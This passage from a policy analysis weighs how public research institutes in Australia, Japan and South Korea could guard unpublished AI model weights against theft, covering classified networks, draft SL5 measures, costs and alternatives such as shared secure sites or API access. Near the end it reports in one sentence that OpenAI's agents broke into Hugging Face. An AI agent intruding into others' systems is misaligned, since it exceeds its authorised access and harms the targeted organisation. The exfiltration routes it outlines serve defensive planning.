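Each of the three countries has stricter rules than its baseline, but none appears to have publicly applied them to the weights of a research institute's own model. Any of them may have done so in secret.

**Australia** has the most detailed technical rules. ASD's Information Security Manual marks each control with the classifications it applies to, up to TOP SECRET. A body classifies information by the harm its exposure would cause, and "serious damage" to the national interest is enough for SECRET. An institute could therefore classify a dangerous model without a new law. It would then need a classified network, a secure building and staff with security clearances. A trusted person would have to review data before it left the network, and ASD would have to authorise any TOP SECRET system.

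These rules would have stopped or slowed all three thefts from the imaginary Saltbush Institute. The intruder could not have reached the cluster through an internet-facing VPN, and the malicious library could not have sent the model out directly. The bribed researcher would have had to get a storage device past stricter controls on equipment and visitors.

**Japan** passed a security clearance law for economic information in 2024, and it took effect in May 2025. Ministries can designate unpublished information about critical infrastructure and important supply chains, including related innovative technology, if a leak could harm national security. Only people who pass a government background check may handle this information, and leaking it is punishable by up to five years in prison.

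The law adds vetting and criminal penalties, which the common standards largely lack. But it mainly protects information that the government holds or shares with contractors. A model that RIKEN trained for its own research would not qualify just because it was valuable. A ministry would have to connect the model with infrastructure or supply chains and designate it. The law also covers who may see information in much more detail than how to build a computing cluster.

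**South Korea** could use the confidential grade in N2SF, its new network framework. That grade covers state secrets and material on subjects such as defence and diplomacy. Each body proposes its own grades and submits the paperwork to the NIS, according to Son. The NIS could therefore question an institute that graded an unpublished attack model as open. However, the framework covers which data an AI model may receive in much more detail than how to protect the model itself.

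The NIS's rules cover public bodies, so they might also not apply to the frontier model if a company develops it. The ministry has not settled the ownership. One lawmaker described a company with about 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, which would give the state a share of about 31 per cent. South Korean law lets the government designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least half of it, or owns at least 30 per cent and effectively controls it. A slightly smaller state share could therefore leave the model outside the public-sector baseline.

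### What would still be missing

The draft SL5 standard is a good guide to what classified-network rules lack, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a list of additions to an existing government catalogue. Four of these additions matter most for an institute.

**Narrow interfaces.** Rules for secrets govern who may open a file, so a cleared scientist can usually read all of it. The institute would still need the restricted software RAND recommends at SL3.

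The institute would need hardware that limits how fast data can leave, such as the slow connection RAND recommends. Classified networks can use one-way devices that let data in and nothing out, or have people review what leaves. But a busy model produces far too much text for people to review, and blocking all output would make the model useless to anyone outside the network.

The limit works better for a larger model. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 20 terabytes. At 1 megabit per second, copying a tenth of a one-terabyte model would take nine days, while copying a tenth of the larger model would take about 185. But some intrusions have lasted much longer than that, so even the larger model would need a lower limit.

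A public institute would have to **check how operations combine**, because an attacker might extract weights through a series of steps that the system allows individually. For example, one approved program could rearrange the weights and a second could send them out as what looks like an ordinary result. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest, among other measures, allowing only programs verified as safe both separately and in combination, which would make the institute's software harder to write.

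A public institute would need chips that protect model weights while in use. Today's chips do not fully do this, and an institute can only buy what chip makers offer.

Other specialists also regard this technology as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It ranked protecting AI systems inside secure hardware fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Cheaper projects ranked highest for cost-effectiveness: a shared library of security guidance, specifications for testing by skilled attackers, and plans for responding to incidents. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. But a small institute could use shared guidance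 and response plans immediately, while a tamper-proof module still has to be designed.

### What the additions cost

Staffing is the first obstacle. Keeping one person at a security desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 38 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. RAND suggests 24 specialists for SL3. Giving that many to each of the 63 South Korean institutions in Jo In-chul's analysis would take 1,512 people, and some of those institutions had only one specialist or none.

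Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the value of the model. If each specialist costs $100,000 a year, a team of 24 would cost $2.4 million a year, which a small institute could hardly justify for one borrowed model. At the same rate, the 100 people that RAND expects at SL4 would cost $50 million over five years, about 1.4 per cent of what the South Korean government plans to invest in its frontier model. A state with the money to train such a model could also afford the guards and engineers to protect it, though it would still have to find them.

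Separate machines add to the cost. The Korean government has budgeted 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, or 390 million won each. Each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so an institute would need about 70 of them just to hold a 20-terabyte model, costing about 27 billion won ($20 million). A model the size of K-EXAONE 2.0 would need six, costing about 2.3 billion won. These figures exclude the building, the electricity and the extra memory a model uses while it runs.

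Security clearances can take months, and an institute may lose good candidates while it waits. Australia normally gives clearances only to citizens, and Japan's background checks cover the nationality of close relatives. If a quarter of a laboratory's AI specialists were foreign, putting the model on a classified network could stop them from working on it. Excluding them might reduce the risk from some foreign intelligence services, but a citizen could still take a bribe.

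The remaining staff would work more slowly and might be unable to publish what they learned from a classified model. Researchers' careers depend on publication, so the best could leave for a university or company with open models. There is no measured estimate of these losses for a public institute.

### Options for institutes

Governments could raise the baseline for every public body. South Korea's NIS took a small step in this direction in May 2026 by adding measures for AI systems to its guidelines. Nobody proposes imposing SL3 on all agencies. The decisive objection is that most of the money and staff would go to bodies that hold no model weights, while about four-fifths of Australian federal bodies still fail to meet the existing minimum.

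A cheaper set of rules would apply only to bodies that hold unpublished weights. They would have to register every copy, encrypt it, log who used it and keep it off laptops. These rules would not stop an intelligence agency, but they would close some of the gaps that the Essential Eight leaves even at Level 3. An institute could introduce them without a new building.

A government could instead create a special regime for a few sites. Thiergart and colleagues propose this kind of protection for AI companies, and Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. A country could build one protected computing centre for several institutes to share. This would make better use of scarce specialists, but it would also give a foreign state one very attractive target.

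The hardest part is deciding which models need SL5 protection. The draft SL5 standard lets each organisation set its own threshold, but an institute that would have to pay for the protection has a reason to set it high. An outside body could decide instead, but it would have to do so before anyone knew how capable the model was, because secure buildings and chips take years to prepare.

South Korea will face this problem soon. The ministry wants to invite applications once parliament approves the budget in December 2026 and may select a developer as early as February, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*. The invitation is therefore the best chance to make security a condition of funding. The ministry could also use it to specify who may invest. Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors. RAND would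 want a developer to vet such investors at SL4.

Another option is to keep the weights at a defence or intelligence facility, which already has guards, cleared staff and isolated networks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts as one way for companies to get government help with vetting. The main objection is that an intelligence agency would gain control over civilian research. This would be especially contentious in South Korea, where many people distrust the NIS. Scientists without clearances would also lose access to a model they may have built.

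A commercial cloud would keep the model in civilian hands. A large provider would almost certainly run the servers more securely than an institute with one security employee could. But RAND doubts that standard cloud services can provide the isolation required at SL4, and the institute would have to trust the provider's staff and the government of the provider's home country. In 2024 Australia announced a more secure TOP SECRET cloud, which Amazon's cloud business will build for defence and intelligence agencies at a cost of at least A$2 billion over a decade. A civilian institute could not expect routine access to it.

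The last option is to hold no dangerous weights. An institute can study published models, as many researchers already do, or use a company's model through an API while the company keeps the weights. SK Telecom intends A.X K1 to be a teacher for models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and these smaller models would suit many scientific tasks. Researchers who need to examine an unpublished model's internals could visit the company and work on its protected machines.

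An institute could also publish its own model, which would remove the need to guard against theft but wouldn't make a dangerous model safe. Every criminal group could then get the model without stealing it, and nobody could recall the copies. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who heads a foundation for open AI software, argues that visible flaws in open models are easier to fix. Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

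The strongest objection to doing without such models is that it means depending on whoever owns them. In October 2026 Bae admitted to parliament that South Korea had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, the model that had prompted the government's frontier project, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. A technology executive told Cybernews that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

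That is a good reason for a country to want its own powerful model, but a weak reason to store the weights at an institute with a single security employee. Such an institute could refuse to store unpublished weights and still do most of its research through an API or at a better-protected site.
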